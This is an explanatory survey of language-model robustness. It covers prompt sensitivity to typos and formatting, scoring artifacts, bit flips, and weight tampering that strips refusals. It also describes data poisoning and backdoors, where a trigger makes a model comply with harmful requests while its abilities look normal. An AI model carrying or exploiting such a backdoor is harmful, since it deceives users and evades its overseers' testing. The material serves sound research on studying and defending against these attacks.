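# How language models fail under small input changes, poisoned training data and altered weights

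## Three ways to disturb a language model

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's behavior depends on the text it receives, the data its developers trained it on, and the billions of numbers that training produced, and something can go wrong with any of these. Researchers study this problem under the name "robustness". In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define robustness as a model's ability to maintain performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts, the texts that users give it. They also quote an older definition from general AI research, which concerns the stored numbers: "insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters".

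### From a question to an answer

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the basic process with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Software first splits the question into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model has a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software replaces each token of the question with its row. The rest of the computation involves only numbers. A misspelt "Speceis" probably matches no single token, so the software splits it into fragments that have their own rows. The computation then starts from different numbers, even though a human reader would hardly notice the misspelling.

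The rows then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer makes two calculations. An attention block moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It can carry information about "wrote" and "Species" to the end of the question, where the answer begins. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, associate MLPs with retrieving facts, among other things.

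Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to a running sum, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the reason why researchers call the sum the residual stream. Write h₀ for the embedding at one position, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention block and the MLP of layer k add there. After L layers the sum is

h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that stabilises the computation. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input one can fold most of it into the neighbouring calculations. (A different input can change the scale as well, so the plain sum is a good picture and not an exact account.)

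A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, including the running sum. It computes them using its weights, or parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final sum by one more table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In a four-token illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. For the question about the book, "Charles" should get a high probability. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Once "Charles" is appended, "Darwin" should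 get the highest probability.

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, a small disturbance can carry through many layers. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that whatever one component adds to the stream remains available to all later layers, which can transform or amplify it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that every component also contributes directly to the final scores, since the scores are a weighted version of the sum. But each contribution is one term among many, and later terms may outweigh it, so the addition alone does not determine whether a disturbance spreads or fades.

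Although the scores vary smoothly, a small change in them can abruptly switch which token is chosen. In the four-token illustration, lowering the top score by 0.4 is enough to put the second token first. All the text that follows depends on the token chosen, so an answer that starts with "Alfred" instead of "Charles" may well go on to name Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin.

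### Where the weights come from

Developers set a model's weights in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. At each position in the training text, the model computes probabilities for the next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. For example, Dolma, an open collection of English text that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens. Most pretraining text comes from web pages that automated crawlers gather. There is too much for people to read in full, so developers rely largely on automatic filters to sort it for quality and safety.

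A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses, one labeled "accepted" and the other "rejected". In the second stage, a model can develop a tendency to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with embezzlement.

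Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Fine-tuning changes all or only some of the weights, depending on the method. A prompt affects only the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, even if it is long or contains many worked examples.

### Input, data and weights

A changed input affects the model only while that text is in front of it. A common example is a careless typo, such as "Who wroet the Orgin of Species". Zhang and colleagues count spelling mistakes, bad grammar and ambiguity among the ordinary noise in prompts. Researchers are most interested in changes that preserve meaning, which leave the correct answer and the information needed to find it unchanged. If the model's answer changes anyway, the model is at fault.

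Poisoned training data acts earlier than a changed input, and its effect lasts longer. Suppose a web author publishes pages which claim that Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*. If a crawler collects them and the filters let them through, pretraining rewards the model for predicting that claim. Jurafsky and Martin describe a cruder case that predates current models. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after launching it in 2016 because it had begun to post racial slurs and conspiracy theories. It had learned some of these from users who seemed to be feeding it such language on purpose.

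*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the effect of poisoning as a shift in the weights, Δθ = θ′ − θ_clean. θ_clean is the weights that clean data alone would have produced, and θ′ is the weights after training on clean and poisoned data together. Usually the developer trained only one model and has no θ_clean to compare it with, which partly explains why poisoning is hard to detect afterwards. Detection is even harder when the poison plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

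The weights can also change by accident, without any training data. *LM-Fix* (2025) lists radiation, heat and electromagnetic interference as natural causes of bit flips, in which one binary digit in a computer's memory switches between 0 and 1. Depending on which digit of a stored weight flips, the weight's value may change slightly or by many orders of magnitude.

Weights can also be changed deliberately, which is called tampering. A company that offers a model only as an online service keeps the weights private, but many developers publish theirs for download. Anyone with a copy can edit the weights directly or train the model further, for example so that it stops refusing requests.

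Further training on bad examples could count as either tampering with the model or poisoning its data, depending on who does it. It is tampering if someone who holds the model knowingly trains it on those examples, and poisoning if someone slips them into a dataset that an unsuspecting developer will use.

### Accuracy, perplexity and attack success rate

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. A common test, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Jurafsky and Martin warn that public test questions can end up in training data, in which case the score overstates what the model can do.

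Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so higher is worse. Take a passage of n tokens and multiply together the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Call the product P. It shrinks as the passage gets longer, whatever the quality of the model, so the definition corrects for length:

perplexity = (1/P)^(1/n)

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Perplexity depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so it is best compared between models that split text in the same way. Damaging a model's weights doesn't change how its text is split, so its perplexities before and after the damage can be compared.

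The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker planted or sought. If 180 out of 200 prompts with a trigger produce the planted behaviour, the rate is 90 per cent. This rate means little unless the same prompts are also tested without the trigger, because the behaviour might be common anyway.

### Chance or choice, average or worst case

*LM-Fix* treats accidental and malicious bit flips alike, on the grounds that both can compromise a model equally. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves out accidental flaws. Each approach suits its purpose (a repair tool can fix damage without identifying who caused it), but the difference between a random change and a chosen one matters a great deal when assessing how fragile a model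 is.

If one weight in a billion were critical to a model, a random fault would almost never hit it, but a competent search would find it every time. A laboratory that flipped bits at random could therefore call the model sturdy while another that searched called it fragile, and both would have measured correctly. Researchers use the term "super weight" for an extreme case, a single weight whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude.

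For text, Zhang and colleagues separate natural perturbations, such as a shift in the kind of text users send, from adversarial ones, which somebody designs to cause an error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest change to the input, within a fixed limit, that produces the harmful effect.

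However an experimenter picks the changes, the results can be summed up by their average or by the worst case. Suppose a model answers the same test under ten wordings, scoring 80 per cent under nine of them and 30 per cent under the tenth. The average is 75 per cent and the worst case is 30. The average is the better guide to how the model will serve a crowd of ordinary users, while the worst case matters more if an opponent will pick the wording. Zhang and colleagues use the worst case in their formal definition of robustness, which takes a maximum over all permitted perturbations.

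A stricter worst-case score uses the worst wording of each question separately, so a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every wording. Suppose the model scores 80 per cent on each of ten wordings. If it fails the same fifth of the questions every time, the stricter score is also 80 per cent. If it fails different questions under different wordings, the stricter score can be as low as zero while the average is still 80 per cent, because ten wordings with errors on a fifth of the questions produce enough errors to cover every question twice.

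A measured worst case is only the worst that somebody has found. If nobody finds a damaging change, one may still exist, because the search may have been poor.

### Collapse, fluent error and changed disposition

A disturbed model can fail by general collapse, which is obvious to anyone who reads its output. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it produces repeated fragments or unrelated words. Its perplexity rises sharply, and its accuracy on four-option questions drops to about 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

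A wrong answer is harder to notice in fluent text, as when the model states in good English that Wallace wrote the book. Jurafsky and Martin explain that training makes text predictable and coherent, but nothing in the methods they describe enforces truth. Perplexity is a poor detector of this failure. If the probability of one token in a passage of a hundred tokens, such as the author's name, falls to a hundredth of its former value, perplexity rises by only about 5 per cent. A test of accuracy catches the error, but only if it contains the question.

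The last possibility is that the model's disposition changes while its ability stays intact. The model still answers factual questions correctly and does well on benchmarks, but it now complies with requests it used to refuse, or recommends a certain product whenever a trigger appears. Perplexity and accuracy can both look normal, so testers have to measure the behaviour itself, for example with an attack success rate, and they have to know which behaviour to look for. To detect a backdoor, they also need the trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* attributes the difficulty of finding triggers to the backdoored model's normal behaviour on ordinary data.

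Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative models partly by what the attacks violate, under headings that include availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The headings match these kinds of failure only loosely. For example, the classification lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, which describe what the attacker damages rather than what a tester would observe.

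One disturbance can also cause several failures at once. A clumsy attempt to remove a model's refusals may also remove some of its knowledge, so researchers should report accuracy or perplexity alongside the attack success rate. A model that produces only gibberish does not refuse harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals would record a successful attack.

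## What researchers take these failures to show

Researchers who test language models by changing their inputs, training data or weights disagree about what the results mean. Some think the models are fragile in general and that making them larger does not fix this. Others think that much of the reported fragility comes from faulty measurement, and that models tolerate much of the remaining disturbance. A third group, drawing on computer security, thinks a model can withstand random changes and still have a few weak points that someone who looks for them will find.

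Hardly anyone defends one of these views in full. Most researchers cited below studied a single kind of disturbance, such as typos or poisoned documents, and drew conclusions about that kind. The general views combine their separate claims, and a researcher cited for a view might well reject it as a claim about language models in general.

### Fragility that scale does not remove

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025, were sensitive to typos and formatting in much the same way as smaller models with published weights. The researchers concluded that their results "challenge this scaling hypothesis", meaning the expectation that such sensitivity will fade as models grow. They describe this expectation as common but weakly tested, because earlier studies mostly used smaller models or tried only a few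 kinds of change on the leading ones.

Part of the explanation may be that a misspelling such as "Speceis" reaches the model as different tokens from the correct spelling. Romanou and colleagues accept that two versions of a question can therefore lead to different computations, but they don't think this excuses different answers, since the user expects the same one either way. They also suggest that wording matters more as models improve, because once most models know the material in a test, the differences between their scores increasingly reflect how well each handles the phrasing.

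*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would protect large models because they train on so much more text. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up" and even become easier, since a larger training set offers more places to plant the same few documents. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, a useful ability that could expose them to poison by offsetting the extra clean text.

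Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a machine can outperform people at a task and still do no better than guessing after an opponent makes small changes to its input. They took this to suggest that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Their examples came largely from image recognition, but if the point carries over to text, training a larger model of the same kind would not necessarily close the gap.

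### Faults in the scoring, and damage that the model absorbs

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that scoring methods may account for more of the reported sensitivity to wording than any weakness in the models does. They found the sensitivity surprising because developers train assistants on instructions in many different formats. Many test programs look for the answer in one fixed form, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so a model that gives the right answer in other words may get no credit. When the researchers instead used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct, much of the variation disappeared. People who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

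On a set of maths problems, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results, so the researchers don't attribute the stability to any special ability of the judge.

There is also evidence that models can tolerate some internal damage. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that most predictions stayed the same when the layers came from the middle of the model. Drawing partly on earlier work on image models, they hypothesise that the residual stream is responsible. This running sum carries earlier results past a missing layer, so training can build many partly independent routes to the same prediction. In their account, the model combines these routes, so losing one seldom changes the prediction.

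The first layer was an exception because deleting it ruined the predictions. Lad and colleagues think this layer works as an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers don't receive the local context they need.

These findings suggest that a modern model usually still has the right answer after a disturbance. If so, alarming results would occur only when the scoring method is crude or the damage affects an unusually important part of the model.

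### Sturdy against chance, weak against choice

Security engineers have long treated accidents and attacks as different problems. The security specialist Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which suffers random errors, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) reports Crispin Cowan's related argument that redundancy can deal with random faults but flaws induced by an attacker need different protection. A part and its spare rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker can look for a part that has no spare. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, the middle layers seem to have spares and the first layer does not.

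Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

The same researchers call robustness a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack works and cannot try them all. They therefore insist that testers adapt their attacks to each defence. Some defences disrupt the gradients, the calculated slopes that attackers use to find which small changes would do most harm. Standard attacks then fail, but the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way.

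Experiments on language models give this view some indirect support. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in the input of several small models. Replacements chosen to do harm disrupted the models more than random replacements at the same positions. Because the researchers picked the positions at random, this result shows that the choice of replacement matters, but not that a text has only a few vulnerable places.

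Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied random corruption of training data in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They mixed random tokens into pretraining text and found that even a large share of them barely raised the model's loss on clean text. They argue that a model can predict the noise better only by predicting real text slightly worse, and that the gain is so small it rarely outweighs the harm. Their proof assumes that noise and real text never begin in the same way. They also warn that a low loss does not guarantee good performance on later tasks.

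Souly and colleagues also used random tokens in one of their attacks, but placed them after a trigger, which created a pattern the model could learn. The contrast with Ru and colleagues' results is suggestive but imperfect, because Ru and colleagues mainly measured loss on clean text, which a well-made backdoor would hardly affect either.

Damage to the weights shows most clearly that a model can depend on a few critical points. Computers commonly store a weight in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that errors in the sign or digits usually do little harm, but one flipped bit in the exponent can multiply the weight enormously and may be enough to ruin a model's accuracy. The storage format cannot fully explain these failures, because *Rotated Robustness* (2026) also traces some collapses to single bits in a model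 that stored its weights as whole numbers, without exponents.

One good objection to this view is that random disturbance is not always mild. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can push the average output of a model's components in a consistent direction, so the errors don't simply cancel out. *SANAI* (2026) reports that unprotected models collapsed at every rate of random bit errors it tested. Critical bits could still explain that collapse, because enough random flips will eventually hit some of them, but in that case a model withstands random faults only when there are few of them.

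It is also unclear how many models have critical weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, but reports that removing weights chosen only for their size had no effect in some other models. Those models may have no super weights, or size alone may not be a reliable way to find them.

Security researchers also have doubts about studying worst cases. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises work that claims a security purpose but assumes the attacker makes only small changes, a limit that real attackers have no reason to respect. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) argues that worst cases are still worth studying because an engineer, for example, may want to know how a self-driving car behaves in the worst situation, even if nobody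 is likely to try to crash it.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines one measure of how well a model resists the worst permitted attack and another of how little its output probabilities shift when the input changes slightly. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Better definitions would not settle the five remaining disputes.

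Researchers disagree about whether rewording a prompt changes the model's answer or only the score. Hua and colleagues say it largely changes the score. Romanou and colleagues think the answers themselves become less reliable, but they asked for the letter of an option on multiple-choice tests, so the form of the reply still mattered. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format, while Romanou and colleagues also introduced typos and stray characters. An LLM judge may itself be sensitive to the wording of its prompt (*JudgeSense*, 2026), so replacing a rigid scorer with a judge could remove one source of error and add another.

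Researchers also disagree about whether clean data dilutes poison. The older assumption was that it does. Souly and colleagues reject this for training that mixes clean and poisoned documents, but they also found that further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor. The effect of clean text may depend on whether it comes alongside the poison or after it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the realistic post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

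Whether larger models are more robust may depend on the kind of disturbance. Romanou and colleagues do not think scale solves prompt sensitivity, and Souly and colleagues expect poisoning to get easier as models grow. But *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that larger models better withstand the same number of bit flips, and attributes this to their redundancy. Lad and colleagues likewise found that models with more layers were more robust. These results are compatible if larger models' spare capacity protects what they have already learned, while their faster learning makes it easier to teach them something bad. None of the researchers cited here has tested that explanation across all three kinds of disturbance.

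Whether a model still works after its weights are damaged probably depends on how the damage changes the running sum. Deleting a layer removes one set of terms, and the others may compensate. Flipping an exponent bit can add a term so large that it overwhelms the rest. The results on deleted layers and catastrophic bit flips are therefore compatible. Super weights are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model can compensate for lost weights, because removing a single number causes the harm.

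The last dispute is whether safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is easier to disrupt than ability. Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model complied with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, while its general abilities stayed much the same. They designed the attack to preserve those abilities, as an attacker would to avoid notice, so the result may not mean that refusals are easier to remove than knowledge. Lad and colleagues measured how well models predict text and did not test refusals, so their work does not answer the question either. A fair comparison would put as much effort into removing a skill as into removing a refusal.

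## Does a new wording change the answer or only the score?

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on a test and 60 per cent on a reworded copy. It may have got more questions wrong, or it may have given the same answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. The early studies of prompt sensitivity measured how large such gaps can be, but did little to separate the two causes.

### From layout to a single character

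In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote a small grammar that generates layouts a person might plausibly choose. The layouts differ in details such as whether a label is in capitals or lower case, whether a new line or a bar separates fields, and whether options are marked (A) or [A]. Their tool, FormatSpread, samples layouts from this grammar and estimates the difference in accuracy between the best and worst, called the spread. Testing every layout on every question would take too much computation, so the tool uses half of its allotted computation to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. In each search, it tests the most promising candidates on more questions.

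With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest reported gap was 76 points, for a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters. Spreads remained sizeable for larger models, models trained to follow instructions and prompts with more worked examples. Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other led by at least two points under a different layout.

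Sclar and colleagues mainly counted the allowed option with the highest probability as the model's answer. When they instead checked whether the reply began with the expected words, the spreads were even larger. This was an early sign that the scoring method contributes to the measured sensitivity.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested changes to the wording of instructions rather than their layout, using 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote paraphrases and a person removed the faulty ones, leaving roughly 200 wordings per task. The models' ranking agreed strongly across wordings on only two of those 25 tasks. On one task, a model called T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth of eleven under another. For 15 tasks, the researchers found two wordings that produced rankings closer to opposite than to matching. Such a pair need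 not be typical, because 200 wordings make almost 20,000 pairs.

On many of the tasks, the scoring program accepted only exact matches with the expected answer, so some of this instability may have come from the scoring. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by an average of 28 per cent and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46 per cent. Scoring is a less likely explanation for results like this, because swapping one verb for another seems unlikely to change the form of a reply. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many wordings and choosing how to summarise the scores according to the purpose. The developer of a general model might want the average, while a company building a single product might compare models by their best wording, since it can pick its own prompt.

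Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested an even smaller change, to the character that separates the worked examples often shown before a test question. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols and kept everything else the same. Scores on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, three small models with published weights. The researchers could put any of these models in first place by choosing the separator. Scores for a Llama model almost nine times larger were no more stable.

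GPT-4o, a commercial model, had the widest spread, from 78.6 per cent with an at sign to 33.0 with a question mark. But a spread depends only on the two extremes. Over the 30 separators, GPT-4o averaged 69.3 per cent with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. With the other separators, GPT-4o mostly stayed much closer to its average.

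Su and colleagues also found that naming the separator in the prompt raised the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B by 14.2 points. Naming the separator doesn't teach the model any history or law, so the model must already have had the knowledge and failed either to use it or to state it in the expected form. On a task that involved looking up words in a dictionary, better separators were associated with stronger attention to the tokens that mattered for the answer, which suggests that at least part of the effect arises inside the model.

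### The case that the scoring is at fault

Hua and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by scoring answers with both rigid rules and an LLM judge. They used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates that differ in their instructions, option labels and required reply format. They ran seven models on six tests. Four were small models with published weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the tests, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, are multiple-choice and mostly about science. The other three, NarrativeQA (stories), MATH (mathematics) and SimpleQA (short facts), require free-form answers.

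For the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method treated the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer. This works well if the model is about to name an option, but one template asks for a reply that opens with "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction puts most of its probability on "I", and the little that remains for A, B, C and D may not reliably indicate which option it would go on to name. On NarrativeQA, the rigid method counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks where the expected answer was "50 years".

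The clearest result was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25, no better than guessing, to 0.90, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written replies, Gemma-2's accuracy averaged 0.90 and the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation. Take K models, and let d be the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under another. Then

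ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With four models, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ drops to 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the average ρ over all pairs of templates for the four small models was 0.30 under rigid scoring and 0.92 with the judge. Since even one swap lowers ρ by 0.2, an average of 0.92 means most pairs of templates must have produced exactly the same order.

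On the other multiple-choice tests, the ranking of the four small models was less consistent across templates. With the judge, agreement was only 0.74 on OpenbookQA and 0.50 on GPQA, and 0.50 is lower than two separate swaps in a ranking of four would produce. Rankings stay stable more easily when the models differ widely in ability, and adding the three commercial models raises the GPQA figure to 0.90, probably because they beat the small ones under almost any template.

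On the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method examined probabilities while the judge scored the models' written replies, so changing the scorer also changed what the models had to do. This makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the judge alone, though it doesn't make the rigid scores reliable.

At least some of the instability reported for older models was also a product of scoring. Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models had outgrown a real weakness by examining two older ones, the first Mistral-7B assistant and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the same generation as the LLaMA-2 models in the FormatSpread study. Scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 for the Llama model and from 0.039 to 0.010 for the Mistral model.

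### What typos, padding and paraphrase do

Where Hua and colleagues left the multiple-choice questions themselves intact, Romanou and colleagues altered them. The October 2026 revision of their study covers four kinds of change:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing function words such as "of", stray spaces, and words run together or split.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.
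- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing, which GPT-4o carried out, replaces words, rearranges sentences or rewrites the question freely.

Some of the changes are substantial. At the default setting, each word has a 50 per cent chance of getting a typo, far more than most people make. Even so, the questions seem to have remained answerable. For the four word-level changes most likely to do damage, GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found only five that had lost something essential, for example because an edit had broken up the phrase "greater than". On a smaller sample, its judgements matched those of human experts 94 per cent of the time.

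The table gives the loss in accuracy for some of the models, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
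| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, not a typical one. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points to runs of extra spaces between words, 4.28 to typos and only 0.19 to spaces around punctuation. Its average loss over the six word-level changes was about 3.2 points. Taking the worst of several scores also exaggerates the effect slightly, because one score would be lowest by chance even if every change did equal harm.

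Every word-level change lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 9.3 points, and every persona, appeal and paraphrase lowered it by 4 to 6, but oddly, padding around the outside of the prompt made almost no difference. The losses varied a lot between tests, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the paraphrase figure runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, a setting many testers use to save computation, and they expect it would do better with more. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may not hold for later models.

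Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by as much as 45 points, far more than either change alone, and the size of the drop depended on their order.

### Wrong answers or unreadable ones?

If rigid scoring caused most of the trouble in earlier studies, it could have done the same here. Romanou and colleagues told each model that it could reason freely but had to put the letter of its final answer inside a particular tag, and their program read only what was inside the tag. This is less rigid than comparing the probabilities of the options, because the model can reason before it answers. But a model that picks the right option and omits the tag gets no credit.

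Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.5 per cent on the unaltered tests and 21.9 per cent with quotation marks around the prompt. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the score with quotation marks was 10.7 per cent. Guessing would give 20 to 25 per cent on most of these tests, and a loss of knowledge alone wouldn't push the score as low as 10.7 per cent. The model may have systematically favoured wrong options, but it is much more likely that it often failed to put any option in the answer tag. Much of the largest drop in the table may therefore reflect how well a small model follows formatting instructions.

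The same explanation does not work for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues tested it with typos, missing function words and extra spaces, and excluded every question for which their program couldn't extract an answer. Accuracy still fell by 2.8 points, from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent, so the model did answer slightly fewer questions correctly. When they prompted it to reason step by step, the loss was only a little smaller, at 2.4 points (93.0 to 90.6 per cent). In the main experiment the same three changes caused an average loss of about 5 points, but the baseline there was lower (78.6 per cent), so comparing the losses does not show how much was due to formatting.

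In programming tests, it can be hard to separate a wrong answer from a wrong score. HumanEval asks for short programs and runs them to see if they work. Word-level changes to its prompts cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The models had copied split words from the prompt into their code, so a variable called "number" might be written in two pieces and the program would not run. Romanou and colleagues note that the intended logic was often still correct. The low score seems fair, since a user would still get a program that doesn't run, but it doesn't show that the model lost the ability to program.

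In the same study, a single change reordered the models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure covers the six Qwen and Llama models but not the two commercial ones, and it counts any swap, even between models with nearly the same score. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.94. Typos lowered it to 0.82 on average, about as much as three such swaps would. Quotation marks and line breaks lowered it further, to 0.67 and 0.63, and those are the changes most likely to have produced answers outside the tag.

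### Dividing the variation between question and wording

An average score cannot show whether individual answers are steady, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Romanou and colleagues therefore separated the variation in a model's results that comes from differences in question difficulty from the variation that comes from wording.

Each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model answers question i correctly, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all questions. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance over all questions and wordings is p̄(1 − p̄).

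Now hold the question fixed and vary only the wording. The variance for question i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 if the model gets it right half the time. The average of this over the questions is the prompt part. The item part is the variance of the pᵢ themselves, which reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model:

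prompt part = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p̄ − mean of pᵢ²

item part = mean of (pᵢ − p̄)² = mean of pᵢ² − p̄²

When the two lines are added, the mean of pᵢ² cancels and p̄ − p̄² remains, which is the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions correctly under 100, 100, 50 and 0 per cent of the wordings. The average p̄ is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Only the third question contributes to the prompt part, which is that question's variance of 0.25 divided by four, or 0.0625. This is 27 per cent of the total, and differences in difficulty between the questions account for the other 73 per cent. Romanou and colleagues call the prompt part's share of the total the brittleness score. The score was roughly half for most of the models with published weights and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

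A model can have a share this large and still be very accurate. Suppose a model always answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other five right under half of the wordings. Its average accuracy is 97.5 per cent. The total variance is only 0.0244 and the prompt part is 0.0125, so the brittleness score is 51 per cent. Wording affects only five questions, but it accounts for just over half of the small total variance because the model gets hardly any question consistently wrong.

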